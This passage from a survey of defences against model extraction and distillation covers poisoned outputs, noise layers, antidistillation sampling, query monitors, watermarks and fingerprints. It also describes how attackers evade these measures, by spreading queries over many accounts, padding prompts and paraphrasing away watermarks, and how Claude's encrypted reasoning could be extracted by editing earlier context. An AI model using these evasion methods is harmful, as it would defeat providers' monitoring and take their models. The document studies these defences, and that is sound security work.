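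maximise 1 − cos(angle between Gᵀỹ and Gᵀy), subject to Σ |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε.

The limit ε controls how far the answer may stray from the truth. The owner can't see the attacker's surrogate, so the defence calculates G from a stand-in network with fixed random weights:

1. For each class, work out how far the direction would turn if the answer were 100% for that class.
2. Pick the class that turns it furthest.
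3. Mix that false answer into the true one, in as large a proportion as ε allows.

Suppose the true probabilities are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the third class turns the direction furthest. With ε = 0.36, the API can mix in 20% of the false answer, (0, 0, 1), and return (0.56, 0.16, 0.28), which keeps the first class as the label. With ε = 0.90, it can mix in 50% and return (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), which changes the label to the third class.

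These are the main results. The first attack used unrelated photographs or characters, as in Knockoff Nets, and the second altered a few real examples:

| Target and attack | Surrogate's accuracy, undefended | Surrogate's accuracy, defended | Accuracy lost by honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, unrelated images | 99.1% | 69.8% | Under 1 point |
| MNIST digits, altered examples | 87.3% | 35.7% | Under 1 point |
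| Bird species, unrelated images | 65.1% | 41.9% | 2 points |

Honest users lose little accuracy, because a confident prediction keeps its label until the false answer makes up half the mixture. But they lose most of the information in the probabilities. On MNIST, reducing the surrogate's accuracy below 80% required changing the probabilities by a total of 0.95, which turns a certain answer into 52.5% for the right class and 47.5% for a wrong one. A bank could then no longer automatically approve only the confident predictions.

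The defence also changes the direction of the surrogate's training steps less than its name suggests. On CIFAR-10, at settings that kept the target's accuracy within 10% of its original level, it turned the steps by an average of 24.9 degrees, even with access to the surrogate's exact parameters. A step turned by that angle still makes about 91% of the intended progress. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) describes a later method, gradient redirection, that changes the steps more.

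Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker here, because the distortion is calculated, not random, and the same input gets the same distorted answer each time. Orekondy and colleagues also tested attacks using slightly altered copies of each image, other architectures and other optimisers. The attacker again did best by keeping only the labels, which reduced the defence's benefit on CIFAR-10 to 9 percentage points.

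The experiments did not include an attacker who tries to undo the mixing. In the example, the first two classes have probabilities in the ratio 3.5 to 1 before and after poisoning, because the poisoning adds probability only to the third class. In a ten-class answer, the ratios among the other nine classes stay the same. An attacker who knows the defence could fit those ratios and ignore whichever class looks inflated. For a softmax regression, the ratios give exact linear equations.

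### False answers to unfamiliar inputs

In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) strengthened prediction poisoning until the target's accuracy for honest users fell to zero. Surrogates for two of the four datasets still reached nearly 50% accuracy. They attribute this to the correlation between the poisoned answers and the true ones.

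Their alternative leaves answers to familiar inputs alone and gives unrelated answers to the rest. An attacker without the owner's kind of data has to query with something else, and a classifier is usually less confident about such inputs. The API returns

ỹ = (1 − α) f(x) + α m(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(1000 (p_max − τ))).

Here p_max is the target's highest class probability, τ is a threshold and m is a second model that the owner trains to give the correct class a low probability. The factor of 1,000 makes the formula act like a switch: if τ is 0.90, an input with a top probability of 0.91 gets the target's answer almost unchanged, and one with 0.89 gets m's false answer. To sharpen the distinction, the owner also trains the target to spread its probability evenly across the classes when given unrelated images.

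Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this reduced surrogates' accuracy by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. With a stronger setting, on a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, the surrogate reached 14.3% accuracy, against 63.6% under prediction poisoning. Both defences lowered the target's accuracy for honest users from 98.2% to about 91%. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports a similar loss on CIFAR-10, where raising the threshold lowered the target's accuracy from 91.56% to 91.23%, then 89.10% and finally 85.14%.

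Even these figures understate the harm, because the test images resemble the training data. The defence treats low confidence as a sign of an attack, so it could give deliberately wrong diagnoses to a hospital whose scanner produces slightly unusual images, or to a doctor with a difficult case. These customers most need to know when the model is uncertain, and they can't tell that the answer is false.

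The defence also offers little against an attacker who has realistic inputs. An attacker without such inputs can try keeping only the confident answers, which probably came from the real model. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that the owner can adjust the two models to make their confidences look alike, and that the attacker would still need many more queries because few would reach the real model. They report no experiment on this.

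### Differential privacy and noise at the boundary

Differential privacy is a standard way of protecting training records. A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a small factor. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding noise during training.

Training a model with differential privacy doesn't hide its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that ignores its training data and always sets the parameters w and β to zero. Its output reveals nothing about anyone's record, yet an attacker can recover both parameters by solving equations. An attacker can also target the parameters of a useful model trained with noise, because once training ends, the API computes every answer from those noisy parameters. Differential privacy can still limit what a stolen copy reveals about the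 people in the training data.

Orekondy and colleagues tested whether private training would at least hinder a surrogate. Pushing the surrogate's accuracy below 70% reduced the target's accuracy by about 1 point with prediction poisoning, and by far more with private training.

To protect the model itself, the service has to add noise to its answers. Zheng and colleagues proposed adding it near the decision boundary of a two-class model, where labels are most useful to an attacker. Their defence, the boundary differentially private layer, returns the true label unless the input lies within a set distance of the boundary, in which case it flips the label with a fixed probability. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes tests with a distance of 0.125 and a flipping probability of 0.48, which made labels inside that zone nearly random.

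The defence harms only customers whose cases lie in the zone. If 5% of loan applicants are in it, 2.4% of all applicants get the opposite of the model's decision, and two nearly identical applicants may get different decisions.

If the API adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can average it away by repeating the query. When the API flips the label with probability 0.48, it returns the true label 52% of the time, and the majority answer across about 1,700 repeated queries is right 95% of the time. The service can prevent this by storing its answer to each input and reusing it. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports that one extraction attack showed the noise layer gives no protection without such a cache.

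A cache doesn't stop an attacker from querying many slightly different inputs, each with its own noise. For a linear model, the attacker doesn't need to remove the noise, because the noisy zone extends equally far on both sides of the boundary and the boundary lies midway between the zone's two edges. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that in Zheng and colleagues' own experiments, the extraction rate came close to 90% with a large number of queries. The layer therefore increases the number of queries needed for extraction but doesn't firmly limit what an attacker can learn. The 2020 paper proposes setting the noise by monitoring the queries instead.

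### Text that teaches badly

A language model can't flip a label, but it often has several reasonable choices for the next token. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use this freedom to produce reasoning traces that are bad training material. The owner doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so the method uses a small proxy model in its place:

1. Measure the proxy's loss on a task the owner wants to protect, such as school mathematics, and calculate the direction g in which its parameters would have to move to make that loss grow fastest.
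2. Save a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny distance ε in direction g. This copy is slightly worse at the task.
3. For each possible next token, calculate Δ = (ln p_worse − ln p_proxy) / ε, where the two probabilities come from the two copies.
4. Choose the teacher's next token with probability proportional to exp(ln p_teacher / T + λΔ).

T is the temperature, which sets how random the text is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The worse copy favours tokens with a high Δ. Training on such a token pushes a student's parameters towards the worse copy, because the effect of a small training step on the loss is the inner product of g and the gradient of the token's log-probability, which Δ approximates. The first two steps happen once, so each new token only requires running the two small proxies.

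Suppose that T = 1 and λ = 0.5, and that the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. If their values of Δ are −1 and 1, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. If the teacher had instead given the first token a probability of 0.99, the same values of Δ would lower it only to 0.97. The method therefore mostly changes tokens where the teacher's probabilities are close together.

Savani and colleagues protected a 7-billion-parameter teacher and tested the defence on a student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy while its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature instead had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. But the defence still gives honest users more wrong answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) estimates that it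 causes about a 40% loss for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher.

The harm to the student's performance may also be temporary. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier evaluations tested the student straight after distillation, but a capable developer would then train it by reinforcement learning. They gave this further training to students of teachers defended at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. Afterwards, students of the first two teachers did almost as well as a student of the undefended teacher, and better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

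Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it left the model with 86% less accuracy, and no one would pay for that. The experiment used mathematical problems and a student model with half a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for large models or for skills that are harder to check automatically.

### A defence that claims to cost nothing

Diao and colleagues propose a method that they call lossless because it leaves the teacher's probabilities alone. It changes only the random numbers that the service uses to choose among tokens. The method targets an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts to avoid attention:

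1. Sort all possible prompts into secret groups, or buckets, by meaning.
2. Count how many prompts each account has sent from each bucket.
3. Generate the random numbers from the bucket and the count.

Within a bucket, the random numbers change with each prompt an account sends, but every account gets the same sequence. Each customer therefore sees ordinary, independent answers, whereas an attacker who sends much the same prompt from 50 accounts may get 50 near-copies of one answer.

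Without prompts, K accounts that each make T requests receive only T different outputs. The theoretical limit on the student's error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), which makes it about seven times larger for 50 accounts. A higher limit doesn't prove that a particular student will be worse, though the paper argues that such limits are nearly tight. With prompts, the theory predicts a large effect only if the attacker's task falls into far fewer buckets than the attacker has accounts.

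That condition probably didn't hold in the language experiments, which used 7,500 or 20,000 buckets and ten wordings of each prompt, so the measured accuracies are better evidence:

| Test and student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% |
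| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% |

The student models kept between 56% and 81% of what they would have gained without the defence. The test also favoured the defence, because the attacker asked every question ten times in different words. An attacker who asked ten different questions would get fewer near-copies.

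The method weakens quickly when the sharing is imperfect. In a test with image generators, Diao and colleagues measured how far the student's images were from real ones, with higher scores meaning worse images. Full sharing raised the score from 8.50 to 29.8. The score rose only to 9.20 when 30% of the random variation was independent and 30% of requests went to a random bucket.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker uses many accounts, given the 24,000 that Anthropic reported in February 2026. But an attacker who knows the defence could give each account its own topic, so that similar prompts no longer come from different accounts, and could do this without knowing the exact buckets. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this workaround, and also that attackers could reword prompts so that they fall into different buckets. They say that the difficulty of discovering the buckets is not a formal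 guarantee.

The defence is "lossless" only within a single account. If 30 pupils each ask for a story about a dragon for the first time, their prompts share a bucket and a count, so several may receive much the same story. Researchers who query a model from many accounts would see less variety than it produces without the defence, so Diao and colleagues recommend offering them separate, undefended access.

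## Detecting extraction and proving that a model was copied

An owner who doesn't want to distort the API's answers can look for signs of extraction in the queries, make large-scale querying expensive, or examine a suspect's model for evidence of copying. The main difficulty is that honest behaviour can look much like copying. Customers sometimes test a model systematically, and two companies can train similar models on similar data.

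### Distances between one client's queries

The detector in *PRADA* examines each client's queries separately. It relies on the assumption that the distances between an ordinary client's queries are close to normally distributed, as are the distances between random points in a bounded space. Attackers who alter a few real examples produce a different pattern. For example, changing each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.1 produces a new image 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away from the original, so the same distance keeps recurring.

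The detector works as follows:

1. For each new query, find the class that the model assigns to it and measure the distance to the nearest earlier query in that class. To save memory, compare it only with a selection of earlier queries that aren't too close together.
2. Once the client has more than 100 such distances, discard any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, for the remaining distances.
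4. Raise an alarm if W is below a threshold δ.

The statistic is

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect the values expected in an ordered sample from a normal distribution. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances don't fit a normal distribution.

The table shows how many queries each attack made before the alarm:

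| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Traffic signs, δ = 0.87 | Traffic signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line searches (Tramèr) | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| One gradient step (Papernot) | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Several large steps towards a random class | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Random colour changes | Not tested | 550 | 440 |
| False alarms | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from the starting inputs to synthetic ones. The line-search attack was detected later because it began with 5,000 random queries, but it copied these networks too slowly for the delay to matter.

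The false-alarm rate is the share of 50-query blocks that triggered an alarm. Each simulated honest client sent 120 blocks, so if alarms were independent, a rate of 0.1% would mean at least one false alarm for about 11% of clients. The rate also excludes a test in which a car photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches. These photographs caused many false alarms at δ = 0.94, the setting that caught all four attacks, so a driving service couldn't use that setting.

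An attacker who knows the threshold can add dummy queries that make the distances look normal. *PRADA* estimates that this takes at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries. Hiding 1,600 queries against the digit classifier would take 14,274 dummies, which would have cost about $1.43 at Amazon's 2016 price. The estimate assumes that the attacker can create inputs at the required distances, but several simple methods failed to do so.

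Using more accounts is easier. The detector runs its test only once it has more than 100 distances from a client, so an attacker could send the same 1,600 queries from 16 accounts, 100 from each, without triggering the test.

### Queries that look natural

PRADA is also poorly suited to detecting attacks that use unrelated photographs, because the attacker doesn't make one photograph from another. *D-ADD* simulated such attacks by sending clothing images to a digit classifier and CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and found that PRADA was insensitive to them.

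A stricter threshold flags more attackers but also more honest customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper limits on the detection rates of a general class of defences that compare queries with earlier ones. The paper studies attacks that search for adversarial examples, but defences against extraction face a similar trade-off.

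In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) asks whether a defence that only observes queries could guarantee security. He calls such a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it prevents attackers from extracting the model. He proves that if a reasonably small decision tree can represent the model, no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound.

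The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The task is to recover a secret string of bits from the parities of random selections of those bits (whether each selection contains an odd or even number of ones), when some of the parities are wrong. If the problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, an attacker can hide structure in queries that no efficient test can distinguish from ordinary ones, then use that structure to learn from the answers. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of detection, but a monitor may still catch attackers who don't hide their queries this well.

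### Campaigns spread over many accounts

A provider can look for suspicious groups of accounts rather than suspicious individual accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the case in which payment and network records don't connect the accounts, so the provider has only the queries. This is difficult because ordinary users also form groups. Students with the same homework may send similar questions, and a company may run one script from several accounts.

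If an honest group sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign, the chance of detecting the campaign is at most α/π, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and π is the probability that such a group appears in a given week. With α = 1% and π = 10%, no test can catch the campaign in more than 10% of weeks.

Khilar tested several detectors on real chatbot conversations, treating each internet address as an account. The detectors convert each account's queries into a topic profile, compare it with the previous four weeks' traffic, and look for accounts that deviate together. An attacker can weaken this signal by adding unrelated prompts. If half of an account's prompts are padding, its deviation might shrink from (4, 0) to (2, 0), but keep the same direction. One detector therefore selects accounts by the direction of their deviations and ignores the size.

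In the main test, on 17 weeks of data that had played no part in the design, 50 accounts sent a total of about 1,640 queries a week:

| Traffic | Weeks flagged, basic detector | Weeks flagged, direction-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users only | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics questions from a training dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same, with half the prompts replaced by padding | 0% | 57% |
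| Real users' prompts, chosen to include more mathematics | 0% | 4% |
| An honest customer running a mathematics test from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |

The last row shows that the detectors respond to coordinated changes of topic, whatever the purpose. An alarm therefore justifies an investigation but is not enough to justify banning the accounts.

Evading detection also made the campaigns less useful. Khilar trained a small language model on 3,000 answers from each campaign. The easily detected mathematics questions raised its GSM8K score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. But a different model, which could already do some arithmetic, gained 9.8 points from only 100 mathematics prompts, and natural-looking prompts worked just as well. Evasion may therefore reduce the gain only slightly when the answers mainly bring out an ability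 the student already has. The experiments tested only small students on a single benchmark, and used recorded answers instead of querying a live target.

Detection was also easier in the tests than it would be on a large service. The attackers' accounts made up 14% to 50% of those in each window, whereas 50 attacking accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, no detector combined a useful detection rate with an acceptable false-alarm rate. Attackers could also increase their traffic gradually until the monitor treated it as normal, which reduced the direction-based detector's success from 98% to 32%.

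Extraction that relays real customers' requests may be the hardest to detect. One relay that Anthropic reported used 5,380 accounts, each forwarding only about six requests a day. If each account's requests look like those of an ordinary user, a monitor can't detect the relay from their content. Khilar didn't simulate a relay.

Providers usually have other evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. The largest campaign it has reported used more than 3,500 accounts that all sent the same fixed prompt. Once a provider has linked some accounts, query monitoring can help find others in the same campaign. When Khilar gave a monitoring method 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the total. However, the method was also given the campaign's size and used thresholds that a real provider couldn't have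 set in advance.

A provider can also slow down a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and see whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams with backup accounts.

### Raising the cost of queries

Rate limits delay extraction without requiring the provider to identify an attacker. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, sending the 100,000 photographs that Atli and colleagues used would take 100 days from one account but only one day from 100 accounts. An attacker can't avoid higher prices per query by using more accounts, but honest customers have to pay them too.

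*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making the client's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each prediction. In a typical puzzle of this kind, the computer looks for a number that, when hashed together with the request, gives a result starting with a certain number of zero bits. It can only search by trial and error, so each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, but the service can check the solution by computing one hash.

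The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how much information the account appears to have drawn from the model. To estimate this, the owner trains several models on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. When nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about any one part of the data. When they disagree, the estimate rises and the puzzles get harder. The paper reports that this can multiply an attacker's computing work by up to 100 while at most doubling an ordinary user's.

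Unlike defences that distort answers, this one leaves the predictions accurate. But the owner keeps a separate estimate for each account, so an attacker with many accounts can keep the puzzles easy. An attacker who sends realistic inputs also looks much like an ordinary customer, because the models tend to agree on those inputs. Even the harder puzzles may be a minor expense for a company that can afford to train a large language model.

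### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had reduced the data harvested through distillation of Claude by about 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times, this figure refers to reasoning tokens. The safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, screen requests and act against linked accounts.

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with their next message so that the model can continue its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that someone could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that precedes a block. The API now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are unchanged. If any of them have changed, it returns an error unless the customer has chosen to continue without the block.

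The check applies to all API accounts using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026. On several of these models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked one, which makes it harder to keep using harvested transcripts after a ban.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic uses two classifiers to look for direct or indirect attempts to extract a model's full reasoning. Anthropic also links accounts by similarities in wording, payment methods and timing. It says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start. Since 24 September, it has charged for some requests that its filters block, so that repeated attempts cost money.

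Some honest customers have had to change their software, for example because it summarised earlier messages to save space. Anthropic puts the false positive rate at less than 0.1%. If that is a rate per request, up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests could trigger the safeguards, and some customers could pay for answers they never received.

Anthropic measured all these figures itself, and KultureGeek notes that they aren't an independent audit. They also can't include extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise. Even a large reduction may leave enough examples to teach a model a narrow skill, since Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on only 1,000.

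### Watermarks

Account records can show who sent the queries, but the owner has to test the suspect model to find out whether it learned from the answers. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes two ways to do this. If the owner watermarked the target model, they can query the suspect with secret trigger inputs. Otherwise, they can use the training data.

In a simple watermark, the owner trains the target to give unusual labels to certain inputs, called triggers, such as the label "aeroplane" for a photograph of a cat with a small symbol in one corner. The owner then counts how often the suspect gives the same labels. If an independent ten-class model had a 10% chance of matching each of 30 triggers, independently of the others, the chance that it would match at least half of them would be about 1 in 28 million.

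A watermark that consists of unusual labels for trigger inputs survives if someone steals the weight file, but a surrogate may not inherit it. An attacker who queries with ordinary photographs never sees the triggers, and the target can learn their labels separately from its normal behaviour. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) train the target to process triggers and ordinary inputs similarly, so that copying its normal behaviour also copies the watermark. They could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries to the surrogate, and the watermark reduced the target's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average.

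A 95% confidence level is too low for searching the whole market, because an owner who tested 1,000 independent models would expect to falsely accuse 50 of them. Using more triggers can make the test stricter, but only if the owner has correctly estimated how often an independent model would match them. Watermark tests can also miss real copies. *Proof-of-Learning* notes that attackers may be able to remove watermarks or make them ineffective.

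A language model's provider can put the watermark in the text itself. In one common method, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and makes the model slightly favour one half. A student trained on the text may learn the same preference. If 52% of 10,000 tokens in the student's output come from the favoured half, rather than the expected 50%, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is about 1 in 32,000, assuming the tokens are independent. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found clear evidence of such training when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, using a test that required access to the suspect model's weights.

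Attackers can remove this signal too. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried paraphrasing the teacher's text before training and correcting the student's token preferences afterwards. Targeted paraphrasing and the correction both eliminated the inherited watermark, and the correction also preserved what the student had learned.

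### Fingerprints

A fingerprint uses a peculiarity that the target already has, so the owner doesn't need to change the model. Adversarial examples are a natural choice because an input that fools the target often fools its surrogates. But it may also fool unrelated models.

In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021) therefore look for adversarial examples that fool surrogates but not independent models. The owner trains some models of each kind and keeps the inputs that best separate them. If the suspect model makes the same mistakes on enough of these inputs, the test identifies it as a copy. In their experiments, the test separated surrogates from independent models perfectly.

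How well a test protects against false accusations depends on how many independent models the owner has tried it on and how varied they are. If none of 20 triggers the test, the actual rate of false accusations could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It could be even higher for a rival's model that resembles the target more closely than those 20 do.

A dishonest owner can exploit the same weakness. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) shows how an accuser can submit adversarial examples that fool independent models and present those models' errors as proof of copying. The method worked against several kinds of ownership test and produced a false claim against Amazon's Rekognition service. Registering the inputs in advance doesn't prevent this, because they can also fool models that the accuser has never seen. A court would therefore need to know how the accuser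 chose the inputs, as well as how often the suspect model gave the expected outputs.

Comparing the output subspaces that Finlayson and colleagues studied wouldn't normally identify a surrogate trained on the target's text, because the surrogate learns its own last layer, which determines the subspace.

### Dataset inference

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) tests a suspect model for knowledge of the target's private training data. A model's training examples tend to lie further from its decision boundaries than new examples do. A surrogate can inherit some of this difference from the target's answers, even if the attacker never had the training data.

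The owner chooses some private training records and some comparable records that the target model hasn't seen, then measures how far each lies from the suspect model's decision boundaries. A scoring model converts these distances into a score for each record, and the owner tests statistically whether the private records score higher on average than the unseen ones. In the original experiments, owners could claim with more than 99% confidence that a model was stolen while revealing only 50 private records.

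That confidence level limits false accusations only if an independent model would behave the same way on both sets. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that the test could wrongly identify a model as a copy, with high confidence, when it had been trained on entirely different records from the same distribution. An attacker could also avoid detection by training the copy to resist adversarial examples, which evens out the distances to the boundaries but reduces accuracy somewhat. If both developers trained on the same public data, a positive result wouldn't show that one had copied the other.

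Training records might help settle such disputes. *Proof-of-Learning* proposes that developers save intermediate versions of a model and details of its training, so that others can repeat selected steps and check that they lead to the final weights. A company that had only stolen a weight file would struggle to produce these records. But a company that had trained a surrogate on another model's answers would have genuine records of that training, so an investigator would still have to find out where the training examples came from.
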